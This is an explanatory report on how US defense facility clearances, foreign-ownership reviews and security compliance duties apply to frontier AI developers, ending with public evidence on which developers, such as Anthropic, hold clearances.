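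TurboFCL is "a preparatory tool only", a DARPA spokesperson told ClearanceJobs. It has no direct connection to DCSA's systems, and it doesn't change the rules or give a company a sponsor. DARPA's original plan also covered the questionnaires that company leaders complete for their personnel clearances, but ClearanceJobs reports that development now focuses on the facility clearance forms and may add personnel clearances later. The software may therefore reduce how many times a package goes back and forth, but it can't shorten a chief executive's background investigation or the review of a foreign investor.

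Neither DARPA nor ClearanceJobs gives a return rate or processing time for packages prepared with TurboFCL, so its effect is unknown. One test would be to compare DCSA's return rates for those packages and for others, though companies that volunteer to test the software may be more diligent than average, which could bias the comparison. A frontier AI developer, which can afford specialist lawyers, probably has less to gain from TurboFCL than the small firms DARPA had in mind.

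MITRE recommends that DCSA use or partner with tools such as TurboFCL to sort incoming packages and show companies where their cases stand. This could help even companies with good lawyers, since they too wait for DCSA's reviewers. It would require a connection to DCSA's systems that TurboFCL currently lacks.

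## How do foreign investors and parent companies affect eligibility?

A company with foreign investors, or even a foreign parent, can get a facility clearance. But if DCSA finds that it is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), it is ineligible until it has safeguards in place that satisfy the agency. These safeguards range from a board resolution to an arrangement in which cleared Americans cast all the foreign owner's votes.

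Under the current eCFR text of section 117.11, a company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, and using that power could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm work on a classified contract. This applies even if the foreign interest has never used the power. There is no minimum shareholding, and the power can come from a contract or from influence over the election of a single director.

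DCSA weighs eight factors together:

- any record of espionage against US targets
- any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without authorization
- the record of compliance with US laws and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, up to the ultimate parent company
- security agreements between the United States and the foreign country
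- ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company

The regulation assigns no weights to these factors. Two investors with 8 percent stakes could therefore get different treatment, for example if one is a pension fund from a close ally and the other belongs to a government that spies on American companies.

A cleared company that comes under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates safeguards in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk. But an applicant under FOCI can't get a clearance until the safeguards are in place.

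### The foreign-interest form

Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*. The May 2025 revision has nine yes-or-no questions.

| Subject | A company answers "yes" if |
|---|---|
| 1. Ownership | Foreign persons own 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, directly or indirectly |
| 2. Holdings abroad | It owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business |
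| 3. Leadership | A foreign person sits on its board or holds a management position |
| 4. Control | A foreign person has the power, used or not, to control board or management appointments or any of its decisions |
| 5. Contracts | It has any contract or arrangement with a foreign person |
| 6. Debt | It owes anything to a foreign person |
| 7. Income | In its last fiscal year, 5 percent or more of its revenue or net income came from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from foreign persons in total |
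| 8. Outside positions | One of its managers works for, advises or represents a foreign person |
| 9. Anything else | Other information suggests that a foreign person could influence it in a way that endangers government information or contracts |

The government revised the form again in February 2026, according to the General Services Administration's web page *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, gives the same number of questions and the same ownership and revenue thresholds for the new version. The 2025 revision had cut the threshold for total foreign revenue from 30 percent to 15 percent, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described as one of that revision's most significant changes.

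A company must report debt of any size owed to a foreign person, or to an American company that a foreign person owns or controls. It must also describe the collateral and loan conditions and, if the lender can convert the debt into shares, report the stake the lender would then hold.

A frontier AI developer will almost certainly answer "yes" to several questions. A subsidiary in London or Tokyo counts as a holding abroad, and a single foreign customer is enough to require a "yes" to question 5. That question's instructions also list visa sponsorships among the arrangements to consider, which matters for companies that recruit researchers from abroad. A company with many small foreign contracts unrelated to defense can report totals by country. But it must individually identify foreign suppliers whose products or services it uses in government work, and foreign providers of information technology,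 recruiting and other services that substantially aid its operations. This would probably include a foreign firm that labels training data or runs one of the developer's data centers. The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average, but a company like this would probably need longer.

"Yes" answers do not disqualify a company. DCSA uses them to decide whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk that creates and what would reduce it. The company can dispute the finding through DCSA's appeal channels. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

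### Remedies for foreign ownership

If the problem is a loan, a contract or dependence on foreign customers, the company may be able to fix it directly. The examples in Section 117.11 include changing or ending a loan agreement, reducing foreign income, and separating the part of the company that does classified work from the rest. Foreign ownership has separate remedies, listed here from mildest to most severe.

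| Remedy | When it may be adequate | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't elect a director and has no right to a board seat | No change required | Any access to the company's classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared outside director, alongside the owner's representative | Unauthorized access to classified information |
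| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Cleared outside directors, with the owner's representatives in a minority | A board majority and unauthorized access to classified information |
| Proxy agreement | DCSA decides that the owner should not exercise its votes | All the proxy holders, who must be cleared US citizens | Its voting rights, though it keeps legal title to the shares |
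| Voting trust | As for a proxy agreement | All the trustees, who must be cleared US citizens | Its voting rights and legal title to the shares |

The regulation sets no separate conditions for using a proxy agreement or voting trust. DCSA decides whether to use one of these or a special security agreement, and it can also combine remedies.

In a board resolution, the directors identify the foreign shareholder and its shares, acknowledge the company's security obligations, and certify that the shareholder will not have access to classified information and can be prevented from getting it. They must confirm to DCSA every year that the resolution is still effective.

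The other four remedies bring new people into the company's governance. Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the country and hold clearances at the company's level. New appointees cannot have had any previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner, so an AI developer could not appoint a cleared American already on its board or a long-standing adviser.

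These people join cleared officers of the company on a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board that oversees the protection of classified information. The facility security officer reports to this committee. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year, and its chair must file an annual report that covers any breaches of the agreement.

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner still receives the financial benefits of ownership. It can also keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling the company's main assets, merging it or putting it into bankruptcy. The company must otherwise be able to operate independently of the owner. An American subsidiary that sells its foreign parent's AI model and runs it on the parent's computers would find it difficult to meet this condition.

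DCSA can require further plans before it treats a remedy as final. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the foreign owner's. A technology control plan limits what non-citizen employees and visitors can see, with measures such as distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. Every remedy except a board resolution requires a technology control plan, and DCSA can also require one with a board resolution. For an AI company with many foreign researchers, this plan might affect daily work more than the new directors.

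### Proscribed information

A company under a special security agreement can see Secret information in the ordinary way but may need extra approval for "proscribed information". This term covers five categories:

- Top Secret information
- special access programs, which have tighter controls than their classification level alone would require
- sensitive compartmented information (SCI)
- Restricted Data about nuclear weapons
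- communications security information, such as material used to encrypt government messages

The approval is called a national interest determination, and it finds that giving the company access to the information is consistent with US national security. DCSA makes the determination for its contractors. For three categories, it must also ask the agency that controls the information to agree: the Director of National Intelligence for SCI, the Department of Energy for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security. A company can start work with one category while it waits for a decision on another.

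If an American AI company with a controlling foreign owner wins a contract to analyze intelligence reports that contain sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a special security agreement would normally require a national interest determination and the Director of National Intelligence's agreement. A proxy agreement or voting trust would require neither, because those arrangements don't limit the information the company can access. The owner would therefore have to choose between being represented on the board and letting the company avoid the determination process.

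A determination can cover a program, a project or a single contract. For the three categories that other agencies control, renewing a contract on the same terms doesn't require a new determination. Some companies under special security agreements are exempt. The regulation cites section 842 of the 2019 defense authorization act as one law that can remove the requirement.

### Clearances without a remedy

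In exceptional cases, DCSA can grant a limited clearance, restricted to one contract, to a company that cannot or will not adopt any of these remedies. The sponsoring agency must tell DCSA that access is essential to the work. The United States must normally have an industrial security agreement with the country the influence comes from, although DCSA can waive this for a compelling need.

A limited clearance also allows a narrow exception to the citizenship rule that stopped the Canadian chief executive. Key managers other than the facility security officer may be citizens of the country the foreign influence comes from, if that country has given the United States security assurances. However, this would help with only one contract, and the restrictions on access would apply to all the company's staff, including Americans. If a foreign government owns or controls the company, a limited clearance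 cannot cover proscribed information.

A foreign government can also sponsor a foreign company's American subsidiary for a limited clearance if it wants to give the subsidiary work involving information that the foreign government itself classified.

### Parents and subsidiaries

A company that wants to keep classified work apart from the rest of its business generally needs a separate legal entity. If it uses a branch office or division, section 117.9(i) requires the head office to have a clearance as high as that of any of its sites. With a subsidiary, as in the Canadian founder's case, DCSA may let the parent stay uncleared. If DCSA decides under section 117.9(j) that the parent needs a clearance, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

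That paragraph contains no test for when DCSA must clear a parent, so a company cannot be sure in advance that its parent can be excluded. A parent incorporated abroad could not hold an ordinary facility clearance because it would not be organized under US law. Its American subsidiary would need both an exclusion and one of the FOCI remedies.

Setting up a government subsidiary means fewer people have to follow the clearance rules, but DCSA still considers foreign ownership of the parent. The ownership question on SF 328 covers indirect stakes, and DCSA reviews every parent in the chain. If a foreign fund controls the parent, it also indirectly controls the subsidiary. The subsidiary may then need separate networks, and it generally can't share an address with a foreign parent or affiliate. It also needs DCSA to approve a plan covering any services it and its parent provide to each other.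 For an AI developer, that plan would presumably have to cover model updates, technical support and computing power, because the subsidiary would have little to sell without them.

### Foreign money in AI developers

State-owned foreign funds have invested in at least one leading US AI developer. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, co-led a May 2026 funding round for Anthropic (GIC, 2026). Other significant investors included Temasek, also owned by Singapore's government, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's best-known foreign investor is SoftBank, a Japanese company that is not state-owned. This difference matters because ownership by a foreign government is one of DCSA's eight factors.

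The list of investors in a funding round doesn't show how many votes each one received. The instructions for SF 328 require a company to identify investors from the same country if their combined stake reaches 5 percent. A company would therefore have to list two Singaporean funds that hold 3 percent each, even though neither reaches 5 percent alone.

Voting rights can differ greatly from financial stakes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a stock market listing, describes several kinds of shares. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have almost none. A company organized by Anthropic's co-founders was to receive a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of Anthropic's board.

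Suppose a developer with a similar structure has 800 million voting shares and 200 million non-voting shares, and its founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. A Gulf state's fund buys 60 million of the voting shares.

- Its financial stake is 60 million out of 1 billion shares, or 6 percent.
- It owns 60 million of the 800 million voting shares, or 7.5 percent of that class, so the company must answer "yes" to the ownership question.
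- The voting shares together carry 49.9 percent of the votes, so the fund has 7.5 percent of 49.9 percent, or about 3.7 percent.

With 3.7 percent of the votes, the fund can't elect a director. If it also has no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be adequate under the regulation. If its investment agreement lets it name one director, the regulation's description of a security control agreement fits better, even though the fund holds the same shares.

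Now suppose the founders give up their special share, the trust gives up its power to elect directors, and the fund increases its holding to 600 million voting shares. The fund would then have 60 percent of the company's value and 75 percent of the votes. It would effectively control the company, which would need a special security agreement or a stricter remedy.

A company may also have to answer "yes" to the ownership question because of an investor with no voting power. If the fund had instead bought only 10 million non-voting shares, it would own 1 percent of the company, but the answer would still be "yes" because those shares are 5 percent of the non-voting class.

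A structure that limits outside investors' power also concentrates power in a few people, so their nationality matters. If a foreign citizen controlled the founders' special share, or foreign trustees could choose most of the board, the company would have to disclose that under question 4, and it would be a greater concern than the fund's small vote.

The remedy a real developer would need also depends on debts, contracts, side agreements and the investor's home country. DCSA considers all of these and can ask for stronger measures than the share structure alone would suggest.

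DCSA would also have to look at SpaceX when assessing xAI, the developer of Grok. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as xAI's owner, so a foreign stake in SpaceX is an indirect stake in xAI.

Some developers may already have discussed foreign investors with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. CFIUS approval doesn't determine the outcome of the review for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI). If a deal involves a company that needs access to classified information, the two reviews run in parallel, with different deadlines and considerations.

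### What a stock market listing changes

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 20, 2026. A listed company cannot choose all its shareholders. Many investors hold shares through brokers, so the company's records may not show who they are.

If 5 percent or more of a class of voting shares is held in names that conceal the real owners, SF 328 requires the company to identify each foreign institution with at least 5 percent of the voting shares. The company must also report whether any investor has influenced management appointments or company strategy, and supply the public filings that large shareholders make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

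The 5 percent threshold allows very large investments in a company of this size. *Axios* reported in June that Anthropic might list at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, ignoring differences between share classes, a foreign fund could own $49 billion of stock without reaching 5 percent. That stake would carry little voting power on its own, but the fund might gain influence through a contract or loan, which the company would have to disclose under other questions.

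A stock market listing may also make foreign influence easier to manage. Private investors often negotiate board seats and vetoes that end when a company goes public, and a shareholder with only ordinary shares has fewer ways to direct the business.

Large negotiated investments can continue, however. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside Anthropic's offering and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered it financing. Both investors are American, so these deals do not in themselves create foreign ownership. If a foreign supplier bought 5 percent of a developer's shares, sold it equipment and lent it money, the developer would answer "yes" to questions about ownership, contracts and debt.

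### Extending the review to unclassified contracts

Developers that stay out of the NISP may still face a FOCI review. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 requires many defense contractors to disclose their owners and reduce foreign influence even if they do no classified work. On May 7, 2026, the Department of Defense proposed a rule to put this requirement into effect (Federal Register, 2026).

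The rule would cover contracts worth more than $5 million. Bidders would file SF 328 with DCSA, and contracting officers could not award a contract, modify it or extend it through an option unless DCSA's online system listed the company as eligible. If officials found a risk that the company could reduce, it would have to agree to do so within 90 days of the award. Companies seeking facility clearances, by contrast, need safeguards in place before they see anything classified. The 90-day deadline looks hard to meet unless DCSA accepts much simpler measures for unclassified work, because MITRE gives 40 weeks or more for a foreign-interest review and safeguards.

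Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior defense official decided that a contract posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. Most AI developers sell the military versions of their commercial products, so that official's decision could determine whether the rule affects them. A model that handles sensitive military data seems an obvious candidate for losing the exemption. The rule would also cover subcontractors, so a developer that avoided needing a facility clearance by working through an integrator could still have to disclose its investors.

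The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies, about three times the number of cleared facilities. Contract lawyers and industry groups warned that the rule could delay purchases and that the commercial exemption was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The concern about delay is reasonable because DCSA would take on this work with an online system it is still trying to replace.

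The rule was still a proposal when public comments closed on July 6, 2026. In May, the law firm Covington expected a final version later that year (*Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026). Congress was already considering a wider version. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027, which was awaiting action by the full Senate in July, would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000 (Covington, *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). At that level, even a small pilot project with an AI developer could require disclosure unless the commercial exemption applied.

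## What must a cleared company do?

Every cleared company must appoint security officials, train its cleared employees, report certain events to the government, inspect its own security program each year and cooperate with DCSA's reviews. These duties apply even if no classified document enters its offices. A company that stores classified material or runs classified computers must also meet requirements for safes, secure rooms, alarms and those computers.

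### The officials in charge

The senior management official, usually the chief executive, is accountable for the whole program and cannot delegate that accountability. The eCFR's *Procedures*, section 117.7 of the NISPOM, also requires this person to appoint the facility security officer (FSO) and the insider threat official in writing, and to stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations. If a deputy at an AI start-up runs the government team, the chief executive still answers to DCSA for how that team handles classified information.

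The senior management official must also make decisions using classified threat reports. A chief executive in that role who held a clearance but declined every classified briefing would have trouble meeting this requirement.

An insider threat program has to gather, combine and report signs of trouble that different departments may hold. For example, the personnel office might know that an engineer is in a bitter dispute with her manager, the IT team might notice that she has copied thousands of files, and the FSO might learn that she failed to report a trip abroad. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but the insider threat official should see all three. A corporate group can run one program for all its companies, but each cleared company must separately appoint the official in charge.

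### Inspections and their results

A cleared company must formally inspect itself at least once a year. The inspection covers its classified work, any classified computer systems and the insider threat program. The company keeps a written report of what it found and fixed until DCSA completes its next review. The senior management official certifies to DCSA each year that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the company has corrected the problems.

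DCSA usually gives notice of its own reviews but can arrive unannounced. Its staff can question employees and examine any area or container the company controls, although they should avoid intruding unnecessarily into personal belongings. A company that refuses to take part in a review cannot keep its clearance.

At the end of a review, DCSA rates how effectively the company protects classified information. GAO reports that the rating affects how long the company has to fix any problems, and that serious weaknesses can lead DCSA to invalidate or revoke the clearance. If DCSA finds "marginal" or "unsatisfactory" conditions at a subcontractor, it informs the prime contractor, so the subcontractor could lose work after a poor review.

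GAO counts violations separately from vulnerabilities. A violation is an incident that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. In total, 815 violations were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, and DCSA had closed 576 of them by September. Executive Gov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* reports that nearly 60 percent of violations were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, as when an engineer mentions a Secret detail in an ordinary email.

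A vulnerability is a weakness in a company's program that someone could exploit. DCSA listed 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025.

| Category | Open vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, including those for security officials and insider threats | 231 | 22.4% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% |
| Decisions and records about who has access | 162 | 15.7% |
| Reporting | 137 | 13.3% |
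| Computer systems | 111 | 10.8% |
| Everything else, including physical safeguards | 187 | 18.1% |

The top four categories make up 71 percent of the total and mostly concern people and paperwork. One likely reason is that many cleared facilities don't store classified material, so these are the main things they can get wrong. The totals don't separate those facilities from the ones that do, so they can't show which group complies better.

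Both counts probably miss a lot. Contractors report most violations themselves, so a spill that a company fails to notice may never be counted. DCSA also conducts less than 40 percent of the inspections it is supposed to, according to GAO. In many years, a company's self-inspection may be its only inspection. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late.

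DCSA might review an AI developer sooner than most cleared companies. Its 2024 guidance on which reviews to accelerate or defer lists two risks that could apply to an AI developer: technology that foreign adversaries target, and foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) at a facility that DCSA has not reviewed for more than 18 months. In January 2026 the Defense Department was considering changing how often reviews must happen and giving the military services more of the work.

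### Briefings and need-to-know

Before a new engineer on an AI company's cleared team sees anything classified, the company must check original or certified proof of her citizenship, and she must sign a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. The facility security officer (FSO) may read her clearance questionnaire only to make sure it is complete, and may not share it within the company.

She then gets an initial security briefing and further training every 12 months. If she writes documents based on classified sources, she needs training at least every two years in how to classify them. The company must also debrief her when she leaves or no longer needs access. DCSA counted 338,136 completions of NISP-related courses by contractor employees in fiscal year 2025, though one person can complete several.

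Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company can disclose to a cleared employee only the classified information she needs for her work on a classified contract, even if her clearance covers more. She can't discuss that information over an unsecured phone or in a public place. The company also needs permission to pass one agency's classified information to another. If her team finds a flaw in a model while testing it on Secret Army data, it can't share the classified details with the Navy without permission, even if the Navy uses the same model.

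### Reports to the government

The reporting rules cover the company's staff, its ownership and its mistakes.

| Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion at any of its sites | Promptly report it in writing to the FBI and send DCSA a copy |
| Adverse information about a cleared employee | Report it to DCSA, unless it is only rumor or innuendo |
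| An attempt to extract information from a cleared employee | Report it, whatever the other person's nationality |
| A cleared employee's departure, death, or change of name or citizenship | Report it to DCSA |
| A change in control, address, key managers or foreign ties | Report it as a changed condition |
| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | Start an inquiry immediately and report a confirmed case promptly |

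"Adverse information" includes anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, or suggests that the employee may be less able to protect secrets. The company must report it even if the employee has left. A line of court decisions beginning with *Becker v. Philco* in 1967 may prevent an employee from suing the company for defamation over a required report.

Cleared employees also have personal reporting duties under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, a government-wide directive that covers their foreign travel and contacts. The regulation gave companies under the Defense Department until August 2022 to start reporting foreign travel. An engineer who attends a conference in Paris may have to report the trip even if nobody there asks about her classified work.

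The government also runs automated checks, known as continuous vetting, on cleared people's records. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) quotes a complaint from LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH that unresolved alerts delay employees moving to new jobs or programs. She wants DCSA to publish expected processing times and involve FSOs in resolving alerts. For an AI company with only a few cleared engineers, one unresolved alert could delay a whole project.

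A cleared company must notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a merger with or sale to a foreign buyer, and must include a plan for limiting the buyer's influence. It must also update its foreign-interest form after any material change, but it need not repeat answers that are still correct.

Companies find these updates slow. Industry representatives told GAO that approval can take a year. Jane Dinkel, an industry member of the program's advisory committee, objected to the form's question about agreements with foreign persons because she said it forces companies to spend months coordinating internally over irrelevant commercial arrangements (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026). A developer that sells its models in dozens of countries would have good reason to agree.

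After a confirmed loss or compromise, the company must investigate and send DCSA a final report. The report names the person primarily responsible, lists any similar earlier incidents involving that person, and describes the corrective and disciplinary action. Companies must have a graduated scale of penalties and state whether the person acted deliberately, negligently or as part of a pattern of carelessness. These rules may make some employees hesitate to report their own mistakes, which is another reason to doubt that 815 violations is the full number.

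### Marking, visits and subcontractors

Contractors must apply the government's classification decisions to anything they write from classified sources. If an engineer uses a chatbot on a classified network to summarize a Secret report, the summary restates classified information, so she must mark it with its level, its source, her name or identifier, and when it can be declassified. The regulation assigns these decisions to people, so a label the chatbot adds automatically would presumably need her review.

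The company can challenge a classification it thinks is wrong. It first raises the problem with the agency and, if that fails, files a formal challenge. If it has no answer after 120 days, it can appeal to a panel of several agencies. Meanwhile, it must protect the information at the existing or proposed level, whichever is higher.

When someone visits for a classified discussion, the host must confirm the visitor's identity and clearance. The person who will disclose the information decides whether the visitor needs to know it. A government agency must authorize a larger classified conference, which must take place at a government site or a cleared company's approved premises.

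A company that gives classified work to a subcontractor must write the DD Form 254 and check that the subcontractor has the right clearance and, if it will keep classified material, approved storage. Each company must report signs that the other cannot protect classified information. An AI developer that hires a small firm to label Secret images would therefore be partly responsible for noticing the firm's security problems.

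### Extra duties for storing classified material

A possessing facility keeps classified material on its own premises. Small items usually go into a vault or a safe-like container approved by the General Services Administration. Equipment that is too large or awkward for either goes into a specially built room. The regulation uses both "closed area" and "open storage area" for such a room, which is locked so that classified material can stay outside a safe.

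Staff must check at the end of each working day that they have secured everything, unless the site operates around the clock. The company also has to deter people from bringing classified material in or taking it out without permission. It posts notices that it may inspect people when they enter or leave, but it inspects them only where classified work happens.

Some Secret and Top Secret material needs the extra protection of an alarm. DCSA must approve the alarm before an accredited installer puts it in, and cleared staff must monitor it. If the alarm goes off at night, the monitoring station may send an uncleared guard, who waits outside for up to an hour for a cleared employee. If nobody comes, DCSA gets a report by the end of the next business day. A small AI company with such an alarm therefore needs cleared people on call at night and on weekends.

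Top Secret material requires more record-keeping. Unless DCSA directs otherwise, the company appoints control officials, counts its Top Secret holdings every year, tracks each transfer with a receipt and has two people present when it destroys any of them. The company may be able to show that it doesn't need to number each file on an authorized computer system.

### Extra duties for running classified computers

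To get DCSA's authorization for a classified system, a company first works out how much damage a breach or failure could cause. It then chooses security controls, installs and tests them, and certifies the results to DCSA. After authorization, it has to keep monitoring the system and report relevant changes.

An information system security manager runs security for the company's classified systems. The manager must be an employee who is cleared for the most highly classified information on the system and has enough technical skill to handle its complexity. The job includes writing the security plan, training users and checking each classified system at least once a year. Users must accept that the company can monitor what they do and that the government can use the results against them in court.

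The default security settings put more weight on keeping information secret than on keeping it accurate or keeping the system running. Contracts can set different requirements. If soldiers depended on an AI model for live targeting data, for example, the agency would probably want much stronger protection against tampering and outages.

A cleared company must have a process for identifying changes that affect security, and some of those changes may require a new authorization. An AI developer that updates its commercial model every few weeks may therefore have to leave an older version on the classified system while it checks the new one.

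Defense contractors must also immediately report a cyber incident on an authorized classified system. They must describe the attacker's technique, supply a sample of any malicious software they have isolated, and give Defense Department investigators access to additional equipment or information needed for forensic analysis.

### Intelligence compartments

A company that handles sensitive compartmented information (SCI) must also follow rules from the Director of National Intelligence and the agency that controls the material. One of these, Intelligence Community Directive 705, sets standards for SCIFs, the secure rooms where SCI work takes place.

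The personnel rules for Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) are stricter too. An employee with a temporary Top Secret clearance can see ordinary Top Secret information, but the authority that grants SCI access decides whether a temporary clearance is enough for SCI. Some agencies also require polygraph tests. An AI company whose contract involves SCI should ask the agency about these conditions before promising that particular engineers will be available.

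### What compliance costs

There is no good public figure for what a typical contractor spends on compliance. GAO's April 2026 audit gives only DCSA's own spending on industrial security, which rose by almost 60 percent between fiscal years 2023 and 2025. The 2025 total works out to about $13,000 in DCSA spending per cleared facility. That average includes some of the cost of new software and doesn't show the large differences between facilities such as a two-person office and a missile factory.

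*Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) calls the time and investment needed for fixed classified space a significant barrier, especially for companies new to defense work. It gives no amount, and it was written by lawyers who advise contractors, so it is not a neutral source. But the government endorsed the general point when it announced about 50 shared mobile SCIFs in September 2026.

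For a company with no classified storage, the main cost is probably staff time spent on training, reports and inspections. Construction, alarms and specialist staff could cost far more, depending on the site and the contract.

### Two AI companies compared

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, both hold Secret facility clearances. Alder sends six cleared engineers to an Army base to maintain its model. Birch builds a computing site in its own offices, where its engineers train a model on Secret data.

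| Duty | Alder, working at the base | Birch, with its own site |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Three posts, which one person could hold | The same posts, plus an information system security manager |
| Training, reports and self-inspection | Required | Required, including yearly checks of its classified systems |
| Physical security | Army rules and premises | Approved storage, with alarms and guards where necessary |
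| Classified computers | The Army's systems | Its own systems, which DCSA must authorize |
| DCSA reviews | Possibly remote | Probably in person |

Alder could run its program with a part-time FSO and a few well-organized files. At the base, its engineers follow the Army's procedures for handling classified information, but Alder must still train them, report on them and oversee their conduct. If an engineer leaves a Secret notebook on a train, the matter is Alder's responsibility as well as the Army's.

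The DCSA center for non-possessing facilities had planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews for fiscal year 2026, up from 100 the year before. But it does not take companies under FOCI, so Alder might have to work with a regional office instead if it had significant foreign investors. The center may not be much help even to the companies it takes. All 12 groups of DCSA field staff that GAO interviewed criticized it, and in June 2025 it had only 11 government employees and 47 contractors for about 5,000 facilities.

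Birch has to do everything Alder does and also secure its computers. Racks of AI chips won't fit in a safe, so Birch needs an approved room for them. It can't return a failed drive that held Secret data to the manufacturer for a refund, because the drive is still classified. In return, Birch's engineers can work in their own building with equipment designed for training models.

Alder's arrangement is the better starting point for most AI companies if the agency has suitable computers and can host the engineers. Birch's makes more sense for a long project that needs more computing power than the base can provide.

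### Open research and international teams

Many AI researchers expect to discuss their results widely and publish some of them. A contractor needs government approval to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract, apart from basic facts such as its general subject, its type and usually its total value. This rule also covers sales brochures and reports to stockholders, so a publicly traded developer could announce that it had won a contract but might need approval to tell investors how well its model performed.

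A developer that copies billions of web pages for training data could collect leaked classified documents without anyone noticing. These documents remain classified even after they appear online, and a cleared company must notify DCSA if an employee downloads one. The regulation does not mention automated collection, so a cleared developer would be wise to ask DCSA how the rule applies.

International teams face stricter limits. A non-citizen can get a "limited access authorization" only if the person has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The authorization cannot cover Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to the person's country. For example, a British citizen who is a developer's best expert on a fault might get permission to study it in Secret logs, but not in an intelligence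 system.

Contractors also cannot give foreign persons non-public government information, even if unclassified, unless the contract allows it. Posting an agency's unpublished test results in a company-wide chat channel could break this rule if foreign colleagues can read them.

A company can avoid much of this by keeping classified work in a separate team or subsidiary. Clearance training and personal reporting apply to cleared employees, and entry and exit inspections apply only where classified work takes place. At Alder, clearing six researchers might barely affect the hundreds of others. Separating the classified team would also probably leave the company's commercial model weights outside these controls.

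Separation works less well if the classified team depends on uncleared colleagues. Suppose cleared engineers learn from Secret logs that a model fails when it analyzes one type of radar signal. They can ask their uncleared colleagues to improve the model's radar analysis in general, but they may not be able to say which signal causes the failure or supply a real example. Unless someone can reproduce the fault with unclassified data, the company would have to clear more of its researchers or accept a slower repair.

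## Which frontier AI developers have been cleared?

Anthropic has the best-documented facility clearance of any frontier AI developer. A federal court found in August 2026 that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. OpenAI probably has a clearance or is going through the process, because it has described work that its staff could hardly do if neither were true. The Department of Defense has signed agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI and Reflection AI for AI on classified networks, but those agreements don't show whether the companies are cleared.

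The regulation bars contractors from using a facility clearance for advertising or promotion, which may be one reason developers say little about theirs. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, company statements and job postings.

| Company | Public evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A court finding that neither side disputed | A Top Secret facility clearance, sponsor and date unknown |
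| OpenAI | Cleared staff in a classified deployment, and job postings for NISPOM specialists | A probable clearance, level and sponsor unknown |
| Google, Microsoft, xAI and Reflection AI | Agreements covering classified networks | Use of their technology, but not a facility clearance |
| Meta | Absent from a list of companies with those agreements | No conclusion either way |

### Anthropic's clearance

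In Anthropic's lawsuit over its treatment by the Department of Defense, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the clearance and the 18-month vetting among the undisputed facts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from a parallel case, states that DCSA also granted personnel clearances at the Top Secret level.

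The court's account of the facts gives no sponsor or grant date, and neither does the passage on clearances in Anthropic's brief. The main dated steps in Anthropic's government work are:

- 2024: defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude, including through Palantir, a software contractor
- March 2025: the Department of Defense begins using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms
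- June 2025: Claude receives authorization at FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified data
- July 2025: the Department signs a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million
- August 2025: Anthropic and the General Services Administration announce a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government

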